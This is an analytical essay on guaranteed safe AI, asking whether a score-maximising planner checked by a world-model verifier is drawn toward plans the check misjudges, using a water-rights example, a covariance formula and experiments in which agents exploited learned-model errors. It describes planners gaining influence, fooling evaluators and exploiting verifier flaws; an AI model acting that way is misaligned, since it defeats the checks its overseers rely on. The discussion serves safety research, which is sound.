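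Suppose buying the valley's water rights scores 100, leasing them for 99 years scores 98, taking over the company that owns them scores 95, and the best plan using only the city's own water scores 90. If purchases are banned, the planner proposes the lease, and if leases are banned too, it proposes the takeover. All three plans drain the village wells. The purchase scored well because it gave the city control of the valley's water, and the lease and the takeover preserve most of that control.

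Arbital predicts the problem only when a system searches for results, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the similar options, and designers can't state exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works because anyone can check that no other square is equivalent to it. A pressure limit for each of the city's pumps comes close to this simple case. Much of a planner's influence would come through contract and company law, which offer many more substitutes for a forbidden action. Arbital therefore recommends that designers list the kinds of strategy they permit instead of the kinds they forbid.

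A comment under the article objects that nobody is likely to build a system that maximises a goal subject to improvised penalties, because the design looks doomed. Guaranteed safe AI is more careful, but a planner that picks the highest-scoring plan among those that pass has a similar structure. A stronger objection is that the series of bans can end, as it does in the example when a third ban leaves the city's own water as the best option. Bans fail if there are dozens of substitutes scoring between 90 and 95, or if the wells run dry before anyone notices. The city could also write a clause about the effect instead of the route, such as a minimum level for the village wells. This would rule out all three plans at once, provided that somebody thinks of the wells and the world model predicts their level correctly.

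### From Goodhart's law to loss of control

Maier and colleagues connect errors in objectives to instrumental convergence. They start from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They argue that an AI system's training objective never fully captures what its developers want, and that training never fully achieves the objective. The system therefore optimises a proxy, and the discrepancy is the proxy's value minus the true value. Mathematical results they cite suggest that hard optimisation stays useful if extreme true values are more common than extreme discrepancies, but can become harmful if extreme discrepancies are more common. They consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the discrepancy can grow in any direction that the objective leaves open. Combining this with instrumental convergence,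 they conclude that people are liable to lose control unless optimisation is limited.

The inference needs premise 2, which is missing. Suppose a plan doubles the city's water rights and raises the proxy by 6. The discrepancy is 1 if true value rises by 5, but 26 if true value falls by 20. Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect the purchase in both cases, so it can't be used to determine which one is real. Maier and colleagues never show that gaining resources makes large discrepancies more common. They also acknowledge that nobody can determine in advance how common large discrepancies are, so their default is a judgement.

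Their analysis also concerns selection among trained models, whereas a verifier must deal with selection among plans. Thin data, changing behaviour, missing clauses and close substitutes are the kind of link the argument depends on, but each is only a tendency.

### Influence that models predict well

Borrowing money is an exception, because it expands what the planner can do but is easy to model. The city can calculate the repayments almost entirely from the contract, so it can predict them far better than next month's burst pipes. Spare pumps and larger reservoirs are also well understood, and the reserve they provide may keep the system within familiar conditions during a drought. With a loan, the risk often comes later, when the planner spends the money. A verifier that checks the loan and the spending together will have difficulty with the spending.

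Influence can even improve predictions. If the planner persuades farmers to sign contracts for fixed quantities, it will predict their water use better than if it waits to see what they do. *Performative Power* makes the related point that a powerful firm can steer people towards producing the data it would prefer. Gallow finds that agents with random desires lean towards choices that leave less to chance, which suggests that some planners would use influence this way.

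Errors also occur in routine work. The switch to corrosive well water, which raised lead levels, required no influence. Suppose a plan has 2,000 routine steps with an error rate of 0.1% and 10 far-reaching steps with an error rate of 5%. The city should expect two errors from the routine steps and 0.5 from the far-reaching ones. Premise 2 is still true because it concerns the error rate, but most of the expected errors don't involve influence.

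### Does a dangerous planner prove that good models are possible?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, provide formal support for the reply by Dalrymple and colleagues that a reliably dangerous AI system would show that good enough world models are possible. Richens and colleagues study agents that pursue sequences of up to *n* sub-goals. Suppose that on every such task an agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then determine a model of the environment, and for an event with true probability P the error in that model is at most

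√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method is to offer the agent either-or goals and infer from its choices which alternative is more likely to succeed. Richens and colleagues tested it in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error of the recovered model fell as the agents learned longer tasks, even though every agent failed completely at some tasks.

The bound is weakest for rare events, relative to their probability. With *n* at 101 and δ at 0.1, it allows an error of about 7 percentage points for an event with a probability of 50%, and 1.5 points for one with a probability of 1%. The recovered model could therefore put the chance of the aquifer collapsing at zero when it is actually 1%. The theorem assumes that the environment's rules never change and that every state is reachable from every other. The second assumption is false if salt water has permanently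 ruined the aquifer. The theorem also requires the agent to observe everything, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with a partial view.

However much the planner knows, its knowledge protects the city only if it gets into the verifier's model, which may still use the old price of water rights. Richens and colleagues propose extracting the planner's model and using it to improve safety, but they leave scalable methods to future research. Until such methods exist, a more knowledgeable planner could make matters worse, because it would find profitable plans whose consequences the verifier can't predict.

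The reply is also weaker than it seems, because a planner needs accurate predictions only of the things its score depends on. It can reliably secure the valley's water without knowing what will happen to the villagers' health. Even an accurate model does not close loopholes in the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers have built adequate models by hand where the environment is known or controllable, as with aircraft controllers. They say this may not be possible for AI systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. They propose learned models instead, and cautious ways of representing what people might do. A plan to dominate a regional water market would affect users, an economy and an ecosystem, so this concession is some of the best support for premise 2.

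### Sorting errors by reach

To test the premise, we would need error rates for plans grouped by how far their effects reach. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes a possible measure of reach called performative power, which is defined for a population, a set of actions that a firm might take, and a metric for how much each person's data changes. For a single water plan, reach could be the average change in water use among farmers and villagers outside the city. An auditor should measure this change after the plan takes effect, because a world model that missed an effect would also put the plan in the wrong group.

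Within each group, the auditor would compare the model's predictions with what happened. The auditor would separately count loopholes, meaning harms that people outside the city reported and the specification allowed. The auditor would also need to record how unfamiliar the conditions were, because this can differ from a plan's reach. A new disinfectant at one treatment works is unfamiliar but has little reach, while a standard contract with every farmer in the valley has wide reach but may be familiar. If model errors increase with reach even among equally familiar plans, influence itself is a problem. If they increase only with unfamiliarity, a rule against unfamiliar conditions would address them more directly than a rule against influence.

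Such a study could confirm the danger much more easily than rule it out. If the model errs on 5% of far-reaching steps, an auditor has a 95% chance of seeing at least one error in 59 independent steps. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 such steps without an error.

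## How does the search for high scores turn scattered errors into likely ones?

Models and specifications may be weakest around influential plans, but this matters only if the planner proposes such plans more often than an engineer would. According to Premise 3, the search for high scores makes it do so. A short formula gives the effect on the error rate.

### What selection does to the error rate

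Take all the plans in the base distribution, such as those a competent engineer might propose. Two numbers describe each plan:

- *w* is how strongly selection favours the plan. It equals the probability that the planner proposes the plan, divided by the probability that the engineer does. The average of *w* over the base distribution is always 1, because any probability that one plan gains must come from the others.
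- *e* is the chance that the check is wrong about the plan, meaning that a model error or a loophole hides some harm. Here *e* refers to a whole plan, whereas in the floor of (1 − e)^n it referred to a single step.

The chance that the check is wrong about the plan the planner actually proposes is the average of *w* × *e*. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. Since the average of *w* is 1,

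error rate of the selected plan = average *e* + Cov(*w*, *e*).

The covariance is the average of (*w* − 1) × (*e* − average *e*). It is positive if the plans that selection favours tend to have a higher *e* than the rest, and negative if they tend to have a lower one. If *w* and *e* are unrelated, the covariance is zero and selection leaves the error rate unchanged. For example, if the planner ranked plans by how quiet the pumps are, and noise had nothing to do with errors, the check would be wrong about the planner's plans as often as about the engineer's, however hard the planner searched.

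Instrumental incentives can make the covariance positive. Influence raises *w* if it raises scores, and it raises *e* if it leads to poorly understood situations.

Biologists know this relation as part of the Price equation. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it with *w* as fitness and any measurable trait in place of *e*. The full equation has a second term for changes in the trait between generations that selection doesn't cause. Here, that term would cover changes in a plan's *e* after the planner has chosen it, for example because farmers hear of the plan and start drilling. The short formula leaves such changes out.

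Critics have dismissed the Price equation as a tautology. Frank agrees that it is one, in the sense that it expresses one quantity in two ways, but thinks it is useful because it reveals relations that were hard to see. For the water plans, the city can't work out from the equation alone whether the covariance is positive, and needs evidence for premises 1 and 2. But the equation does show that powerful search is not enough to make errors likely.

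Frank also writes the covariance as a slope times a variance. The slope is how much *e* rises for each unit of *w*, and the variance of *w* measures how unevenly selection treats the plans. A city can therefore reduce the danger by weakening the link between score and error or by limiting how strongly the planner selects for high scores.

### The forty-fold example

Suppose 1% of all plans gain wide influence, and the check is wrong about 10% of them. For the other 99% of plans it is wrong only 0.1% of the time. The average error rate is

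0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.2%.

Now suppose that 80% of the top-scoring plans are influential, and the planner proposes one of these top plans at random. Its error rate is

0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 0.1% ≈ 8%,

which is forty times the average. Here *w* is 80 for an influential plan and about 0.2 for any other. The verifier has not become any less accurate about any particular plan.

The error rate depends linearly on the 80% figure. Each extra ten percentage points of influential plans among the top-scoring plans adds about one percentage point to the error rate. At 40% the rate is about 4%, and at 10% it is about 1.1%, still more than five times the average. If only 1% of top-scoring plans are influential, as in the base distribution, the rate stays at 0.2%. If none are, perhaps because the score rewards thrift, selecting for high scores makes the city safer by lowering the rate to 0.1%.

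The multiple also depends on how common influential plans were to begin with. If they make up 5% of the plans engineers propose and 40% of the planner's top plans, the error rate rises about sevenfold, from 0.6% to 4.1%. If the check were wrong about only 0.2% of influential plans instead of 10%, the average error rate would less than double even if influential plans made up 80% of the top plans.

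To see where a figure like 80% might come from, suppose the scores of ordinary plans follow a bell curve, and those of influential plans follow the same curve shifted upwards. Influential plans are again 1% of the total. The table shows their share of the top-scoring plans and the resulting error rate.

| The planner picks from | Influence adds 1 standard deviation | Influence adds 2 standard deviations |
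|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of plans | 9% share, 1.0% error | 32% share, 3.3% error |
| The top 0.1% | 16% share, 1.7% error | 73% share, 7.3% error |
| The top 0.01% | 26% share, 2.7% error | 93% share, 9.3% error |

A forty-fold increase therefore requires both a large advantage from influence and a demanding search. If influence adds only one standard deviation to a plan's score, even picking the best plan in ten thousand raises the error rate only about thirteenfold. These figures assume bell curves, but a city could measure the shares directly by having the planner generate many plans and counting how many of the best ones reach outside the city. It wouldn't need to know anything about the errors to do this.

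### When the score is wrong too

Influence is not the only possible source of a positive covariance, because the planner's score is itself a prediction and the search favours plans that it flatters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a formula for the simplest case, in which the score equals the true value plus independent noise that averages zero:

expected true value = average + (score − average) × V / (V + N).

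V is the variance of the true values and N is the variance of the noise. Suppose plans deliver 100 million litres on average, with a standard deviation of 10 million, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 million. Plans that score 130 million will deliver about 124 million on average. If the noise also has a standard deviation of 10 million, they will deliver only 115 million on average.

In this case a plan with a higher score is still better, but by less than the scores suggest. Other assumptions about the noise lead to worse results. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and finds that if the best plans are also the most overrated, noise makes up more of any given score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives an example of the harm Maier and colleagues feared from extreme errors. If the noise follows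 a power law, which makes such errors much more common than a bell curve does, the score and the true value can become negatively correlated, so further optimisation does damage.

An overrated plan may be safe and just deliver less water than predicted. The danger is greater when the score and the safety check rely on the same world model. In the aquifer example, one model predicted that heavy pumping would lower the water by 40 metres and the other predicted 76. If the second is right but the city uses the first, the plan will seem cheap, because the pumps seem to have less far to lift the water, and safe, because the nearby wells seem likely to survive. A single mistake raises both *w* and *e*, even if the planner has no influence over anyone.

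### The verifier as a second filter

The verifier removes the harmful plans it detects, so any that pass do so because of an error in the world model or a loophole in the safety specification.

This is true by definition, but it doesn't imply that a plan that passes is likely to be harmful. Suppose 500 of 10,000 candidate plans are harmful, and the verifier rejects 490 of these and passes all the harmless plans. The ten harmful plans among the 9,510 that pass all do so because of an error or loophole. But if a plan is picked at random, the verifier has reduced the risk that it is harmful from 5% to about 0.1%.

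Now suppose the planner chooses at random from the 50 highest-scoring plans that passed. If all ten harmful plans are in this group, because taking other people's water is profitable, the risk is 20%, nearly 200 times as high. The verifier still catches 98% of harmful plans, and an auditor who tested it on random plans would report that figure correctly, but the figure would not help the city judge the plan the planner chose.

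*When World Models Lie* notes that prediction errors can make a safety filter too cautious as well as overconfident. Too much caution leads the verifier to reject good plans, so the city gets somewhat less water, while overconfidence leads it to pass bad ones. These errors don't cancel out, because even if a world model errs equally often in both directions, the plans that pass the check will include those whose danger it underestimated and exclude many whose danger it exaggerated.

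*False Prophets* (2026) describes how this can happen when a world model checks a software agent's commands before they run. In one case, the model assumed that a setting pointing to the agent's workspace existed, as it would on a system that builds and tests code automatically. The setting was missing on the agent's own machine, and the command deleted system programs. The paper also observes that earlier work evaluated world models only in the average case.

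It therefore matters which part of a system has the weakness. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) raises the most concern about helper systems, which developers use to align or audit a main system. A verifier that relies on a learned world model is one such helper. A main system that outsiders can trick isn't necessarily dangerous if it is well aligned, but a weak helper can undermine the alignment itself. The article rates approaches to alignment by how able and how motivated the main system would be to exploit its helper. It calls these ratings subjective and finds at least some risk in every approach.

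### Is the planner an adversary?

Participants in a long debate on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, disagreed about whether a powerful AI system's safety properties should resemble a lock, which has to withstand people trying to open it, or a bridge, which only has to withstand traffic and weather. The person who opened the debate suspected that the lock comparison was a mistake, reasoning that if a system wants to defeat its own safeguards, its designers have already gone wrong somewhere else.

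One reply was that the pressure comes from the planning process. An AI system might be meant to make diamonds, but have a measure of success that also counts fakes, which are far easier to make. A search for the highest score will find the fakes, because they score much higher for the same effort. The system would not treat this as an error, because it never had any reason to rank the fakes below real diamonds.

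The opposing side answered that this singles out one direction of search among many. Making fakes takes different steps from making diamonds. A system that learned from real diamonds will look for plans like those that worked before, such as studying geology or visiting jewellers, and nothing in its experience leads it towards the flaw. They compared the system to a program that generates realistic faces. If you generate 10,000 images and keep the five that a face detector rates highest, you will still have faces, because the generator hardly ever produces the strange patterns that would rate higher.

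The first side replied that choosing the best of 10,000 is fairly weak selection, equivalent to halving the options about 13 times, and that a harder search might reach the strange patterns. A new environment could also contain flaws that never arose in training. And a system clever enough to think of opening a print shop to earn money could also think of counterfeiting.

The covariance formula is consistent with both positions. A planner that draws three plans at random from the base distribution and proposes the best has at most a 3% chance of proposing an influential one, so in the forty-fold example the error rate can at most double. But if training has taught the planner to produce high-scoring plans, much of the selection happened during training, before it drew those three. The right comparison is therefore between the plans it proposes and the engineer's plans, regardless of how many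 it considered.

### Turner's argument about evaluators

Alex Turner, the lead author of the theorems about optimal policies, made a broader criticism of designs in which one component proposes plans and another evaluates them. A proposer that aims only for a high evaluation has a reason to find plans that fool the evaluator. Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could raise a child who cares about working hard, or one who cares only about doing whatever she would rate as hard work. The two behave alike at first, but as they grow more capable, the second child finds more and more ways to earn a high rating without working.

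Considering more plans makes this worse, since the top score is then more likely to come partly from a mistake in the plan's favour. Statisticians call this effect the *optimizer's curse*. Turner argues that simpler goals don't help much. Even an evaluator of flower-planting plans would fail against a sufficiently capable proposer with a wide range of plans to choose from, which suggests that the design is at fault rather than the goal. Turner was about 95% confident that people would fail to train an evaluator that is secure against a similarly capable proposer. Turner instead favours a system that cares about the flowers themselves.

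Turner exempts several cases from this problem. Someone who thinks of five plans and picks the one that sounds best isn't trying to fool their own judgement. The problem should be mild when only a few actions are possible, and it doesn't arise when the evaluator accepts only plans from a short list that people wrote in advance.

Another researcher disputed whether the alternative avoids the problem. To teach a system to care about flowers, its trainers must reward the right behaviour. If they can't evaluate its plans accurately, they may reward the wrong behaviour and give it the wrong values. The quality of evaluation therefore matters under both designs. Turner's distinction still matters after training, because only a system that cares about evaluations has an ongoing reason to look for mistakes in them.

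Guaranteed safe AI differs somewhat from Turner's target. A planner gains nothing from passing the verifier by a wide margin, and Dalrymple and colleagues chose this kind of specification "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". But a score with no upper limit still creates pressure, because the planner gains by getting an unsafe plan past the verifier whenever that plan scores higher than the safe ones. Turner's argument then applies to the score and the check together.

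### Why search in that direction?

One objection left open in the LessWrong debate is that a planner has no obvious reason to head for flaws when so many other directions are available. Instrumental incentives partly answer it. In the argument about influence, the planner seeks water, money and bargaining power, and it runs into flaws because few people have tested the model or the specification in those areas. It could do so without looking for flaws or representing the verifier.

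The analogy of the generated faces does little to weaken this answer. A planner that has learned from human plans may never produce a bizarre sequence of valve settings that happens to confuse the verifier. But people buy water rights all the time, so a planner that imitates successful human plans would readily suggest doing the same, though perhaps on a new scale.

However, the answer covers only errors that go along with influence. It gives no reason to expect the planner to find a flaw in how the model represents the chemistry of a local treatment works, unless that flaw also raises the score. The objection still stands for the many errors that neither affect the score nor relate to influence. The answer also does not help where influence is well understood, as with an ordinary loan. Experiments with learned models are needed to find out how often a planner steers into each type of error.

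None of this requires hostile intent. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2025) describes a similar effect in evolution, which involves no intent. Natural selection acts on how well organisms perform, which is only a noisy sign of how good their genes are. Moderate selection reliably preserves the best genes, but selection that is too strong can favour organisms that were merely lucky.

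In the forty-fold example, the error rate can never exceed 10%, even if every top-scoring plan is influential, because the planner doesn't distinguish between influential plans that contain a hidden harm and those that don't. But a planner that knew which plans would deceive the verifier, and wanted to deceive it, could propose only those, and its error rate would be close to 100%. Wang and colleagues point out that errors in a world model's predictions can also come from deliberate manipulation of its data or observations, and that attributing a failure requires distinguishing the causes. The remedy also depends on the cause. Wider safety margins may be enough against a planner that meets errors as a side effect of seeking high scores, but an adversary would look for harmful plans that the margins still allow.

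### If powerful systems find every flaw

Omohundro made the original case about instrumental incentives and co-authored the definition of guaranteed safe AI. In a 2025 comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann's defence of the approach, Omohundro predicted that as AI systems become more capable, they will probably find and exploit every weakness in safety or security. Omohundro concluded that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and proposed letting no action through without a valid proof, which is easy to check even when it is hard to find.

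The more confident one is in Omohundro's prediction, the less one should rely on a world model that is only usually right. A proof rules out every plan that breaks the specification according to the model. If a planner finds every flaw, the only ones it could still exploit would be those in the model, such as an outdated price for water rights, and those in the specification, such as a missing clause about village wells.

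Omohundro answers that engineers can design systems to fit their models. Chip makers follow design rules that simplify the physics enough to guarantee how a chip will behave. A machine that synthesises DNA doesn't need a theory of which sequences are dangerous if it makes only those on a biosafety board's approved list. These are good examples, but in both cases the designers control what they are modelling. A city controls its pumps and could list the settings it allows, but it did not design the aquifer or decide how the farmers behave.

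Ammann's main reply to doubts about world models is to use a sound overapproximation, a model that allows for everything that could happen. Such a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If it really does allow for every possibility, the part of *e* due to model errors is zero for every plan, and selection cannot raise it. For the purchase of 40% of the region's water rights, the model would have to allow for a very wide range of prices, new wells and new laws. Some of these possibilities violate the specification, so the verifier would probably reject the purchase. The check would then have worked, although the city would lose a high-scoring plan.

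This depends on making the range wide enough in the areas people understand least, and it doesn't address loopholes. A sceptic in the same discussion called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible, and added that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if anyone believed in the guarantee. The second objection is unfair, because monitoring can test a proof's assumptions. The first is harder to dismiss, and Ammann accepts part of it, saying that the approach works best where the science is solid and chaotic dynamics don't dominate, and less well where the outcome depends on what individual people do. The approach therefore suits a pumping schedule much better than a bid for the regional water market.

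## Do planners steer into the errors of learned models, and does built-in caution stop them?

Model-based reinforcement learning offers a direct test of premise 3, the claim that a search for high scores favours plans on which the check is wrong. In this branch of machine learning, an agent learns a simulator from recorded experience and then looks for high-scoring behaviour inside it. Researchers can then run that behaviour in the real environment, usually a video game or a robotics task, and compare the two scores, which a city couldn't safely do with a year of its water supply.

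### Scores inside the model and outside it

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent to survive in a room in the video game Doom where monsters throw fireballs at the player. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a neural network on them to predict what happens next, including whether the player dies. A tiny controller then learned to dodge the fireballs by playing only in the network's simulation of the game. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100.

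In early runs, the controller found a way of moving that kept the predicted monsters from firing and made fireballs vanish as they formed. This doesn't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber made such tricks harder to find by raising the model's *temperature*, which sets how much randomness goes into its predictions.

| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
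|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agent played almost perfectly inside the model but did no better in the real game than random play, which scores about 210.

Those two rows are weaker evidence of steering than they seem. At a temperature of 0.1 the predicted monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so nearly any behaviour would have scored well. Selection can only favour errors that help some plans more than others. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence, because only particular movements made them vanish. The controller could also read the network's internal state, which made those movements easier to find. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the episode, describes such an agent as optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

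Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect in three recent world models that predict the future from camera images. In each of 30 rounds, their main planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and uses those as the starting point for the next round's samples. Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every round, which shows when further search stops helping.

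On a task called Wall, where the agent must get through a door into the next room, the plan succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. By round 30, the plan failed on about half of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

A further measurement shows why. At round 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans carried over to their real costs. By round 20, only 44% did, so the planner was choosing plans mostly on model error. In the covariance formula, this means the link between *w* and *e* grew stronger during a single search.

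Tian and colleagues traced the errors to a fault in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The network learned both rates, and its average error on held-out data looked normal. The search found plans with oversized actions, which worked in the model but failed in the simulator. After the researchers corrected the positions and retrained the model, the share of solved problems that the planner later lost fell from 52% to 5%.

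Not every planner behaves this way. Of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner in the study, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, but the other six lost at most 8%, and two of those lost none. *Dream-MPC* (2026) likewise reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, which it attributes to a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step. Replanning also helped on Wall, where success reached 88% when the planner searched for only ten rounds at a time and had a second attempt. But a second attempt is useful only if the agent can recover from the first, as it can when it ends up on the wrong side of a wall. A city that let salt into its aquifer couldn't quickly remove it.

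Ordinary accuracy measures may miss the errors that matter. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) found that in video games, errors in predicted return concentrate at the moments when the agent scores or the game ends, even though the frames don't look wrong. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that the policy reaches only after it changes. This agrees with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which multiplies the average error by the mismatch between visited and recorded situations.

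### How far ahead an imperfect model can plan

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better. Its theoretical result is that such a pair exists in any set of policies that allows small continuous adjustments, unless the model orders all policies correctly or gives them all the same value. This holds even if the set contains only policies that are close to the best.

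The theorem proves that a reversal exists, which is a long way from showing that a planner will find it or that it matters. A second result is more useful because it ignores small reversals. Let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1. Let δ be the model's largest error in the probabilities of what follows any action in any state, and let ε be the largest reversal the designer will tolerate. No reversal larger than ε is possible as long as the effective planning horizon, roughly the number of steps that count, is at most

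H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

If ε is 1, the most that one step can earn, and δ is 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing δ to 0.001 extends it to about 33, so a model ten times as accurate allows only three times the horizon. For the water plan's 100 decisions, δ would have to be about 0.0001 in every state, including those the city has never recorded.

### Exploiting errors without seeking influence

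None of these agents gained influence. The planner on Wall chose oversized movements because they lowered the predicted cost, and the Doom controller could not buy anything or persuade anyone. The experiments therefore support Wang and colleagues' version of premise 3, in which optimisation favours actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. They provide no evidence for premise 2, that plans which gain influence run into more errors than others. Testing premise 2 would require an environment with other actors and scarce resources.

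The models also differ from the ones that guaranteed safe AI aims for. Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would give if they succeeded. A trained black-box simulator, like those in the experiments, is at level 1, and causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3. An auditor might well have noticed that one unit of action moved the agent two units in the images and one in the data, but would be less likely to notice a missing link between water prices and farmers' decisions to drill.

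### Charging the planner for doubt

To discourage planners from exploiting a model's errors, designers can estimate how uncertain the model is about each action in each state, lower the reward where the uncertainty is high, and then run the planner as usual. Two methods from 2020 established this approach for *offline* reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try out new actions.

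Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × u.

Here *u* estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ converts the error into lost reward. If *u* is never smaller than the true error, a policy's penalised total is never higher than the total it would really earn, so the planner won't overrate its plan however extensively it searches. But the penalty can be large. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, one version of the theory sets λ at 99, so an estimated error of 0.01 cancels almost a full step's reward.

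The guarantee depends on *u* being a true upper limit, which nobody can compute without knowing how the real environment works. In practice, Yu and colleagues estimate it from the learned model's predicted variance. Their method did better than earlier ones on standard benchmarks, but they also found that planning with no penalty did surprisingly well.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) uses a cutoff instead. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the method trains several models on the same records and treats an action as unknown if their predictions for it differ by more than a threshold. Inside the model, an unknown action leads to a state called HALT, which has a large negative reward and no exit.

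The two aquifer models from earlier show how the methods differ. One predicts that the water falls by 2Q metres and the other by 1.8Q + 0.1Q², where Q is the daily pumping in millions of litres. With a cutoff of one metre of disagreement, anything above about 4.3 million litres a day leads to HALT. With a penalty, the result depends on how large the penalty is relative to the reward, which we take to be one point per million litres. If each metre of disagreement subtracts two points, the best plan pumps 3.5 million litres, slightly above the recorded maximum of 3 million. If it subtracts half a point, the best plan pumps 11 million, and the models then disagree by almost 10 metres.

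Yu and colleagues prefer the penalty because it lets an agent take a few risky steps and return to familiar states, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts it to real robots. For a city, this leniency is a drawback if one risky step can ruin the aquifer. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes why a cutoff is also difficult to set, since a strict one throws away useful experience and a loose one admits states that the model can't predict.

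### Filters that treat the unfamiliar as unsafe

A penalty changes the planner's objective, while a *safety filter* leaves the planner unchanged and overrides its actions when they become dangerous. The filter's role is therefore closer to a verifier's.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a safety filter for harms that are easy to see but hard to write down, such as a robot arm spilling an open bag of sweets. A world model learns from images, and a classifier learns to recognise failures in the model's internal representation. The method works backwards from these failures to find states from which every available action leads to failure. For instance, if the robot pulls the bag up too fast, a spill may be unavoidable before any sweets have left the bag. When the robot's next action would bring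 it to the edge of this set of states, the filter replaces that action with the safest one it has learned.

The filter's monitor reached an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 means no missed dangers and no false alarms. The filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered robot trained by imitation. Nakamura and colleagues add that even a perfectly computed filter would assure safety only with respect to the data used to build the world model and the classifier.

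Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example of how a model can fail outside its training data. A car has to avoid two areas, but the training data contain no trips into one of them. When the model predicts a drive into that area, the predicted car suddenly jumps to a safe place, so a filter that relies on this prediction does not detect the danger.

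Their version trains several extra predictors and measures how much they disagree, after allowing for ordinary randomness. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the predicted state as a failure, just like a spill, and steers the robot away before it gets there.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out data to set error limits. It limits false alarms by ensuring that at least a chosen share of familiar steps, say 95%, fall below the threshold. It does not guarantee that the filter will catch any particular share of unfamiliar steps, because nobody has a representative sample of situations that the data left out.

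### When the estimate of doubt is wrong

Pessimism fails when the model is wrong without appearing uncertain. One common way to estimate uncertainty, checking whether the predicted state looks strange, is particularly weak. Seo and colleagues warn that a world model can turn an unfamiliar situation into a prediction that looks perfectly familiar, as with the jumping car, so the check finds nothing. Tian and colleagues confirmed this by testing whether scores based on predictions alone could distinguish failed plans from successful ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example achieved 0.47 on the Wall task, and no score of this kind exceeded 0.63 on any task.

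Penalising disagreement between models works better. When Tian and colleagues did this with five predictors, success on Wall rose from 39% to 61%. Another method raised it to 76%. It uses a small network to infer movements from the predicted states, and penalises plans whose movements don't match. But on one task where the planner was already sound, this check lowered success from 67% to 52%.

Limiting plans to familiar actions was not enough either. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, almost all the misleading plans used actions within the range of the training data but combined them in ways the model mispredicted. The same could happen with contracts, since the city may have bought, leased and sold water rights many times but never done all three across a whole valley.

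Shared assumptions among the models in a group are the most serious weakness when a plan gains influence. If the city trains five models of water prices on the years when it was a small buyer, all five may leave out the effect of its own purchases and predict an unchanged price for 40% of the rights. Because the predictions match, the planner receives no penalty. Pessimism discourages gaining influence only when it makes the models' predictions differ. It also does nothing about loopholes, since five accurate models can all predict that the village wells will run dry, and the planner still receives no penalty.

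### Sets of possibilities

The formal counterpart of a pessimistic penalty is for the verifier to require that a plan be acceptable under every probability the evidence supports, instead of relying on a single estimate. Economists use the term *Knightian uncertainty* for cases where the evidence supports a set of probabilities but doesn't single one out.

Suppose the specification allows at most a 2% chance that the village wells fail. The chance of failure is 4% if local farmers respond to the plan by drilling and 0.5% if they don't. With a single estimate of 30% for the chance of drilling, the overall chance of failure is 1.55%, and the plan passes. If the evidence supports only a range from 10% to 60%, the worst case is 2.6%, and the plan fails.

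Dalrymple and colleagues propose something stronger for people, whom they doubt anyone can model both accurately and intelligibly. The world model can be *nondeterministic*, meaning that it lists the ways each person might behave and assigns no probabilities to them. The verifier has to show that the plan is safe for every combination. In the example it would assume that the farmers drill, and use the full 4%. A plan also gets no credit for persuading people, because the model never promises that persuasion will work. (Dalrymple has proposed combining this kind of uncertainty with a penalty for plans that divert the world from its expected course.)

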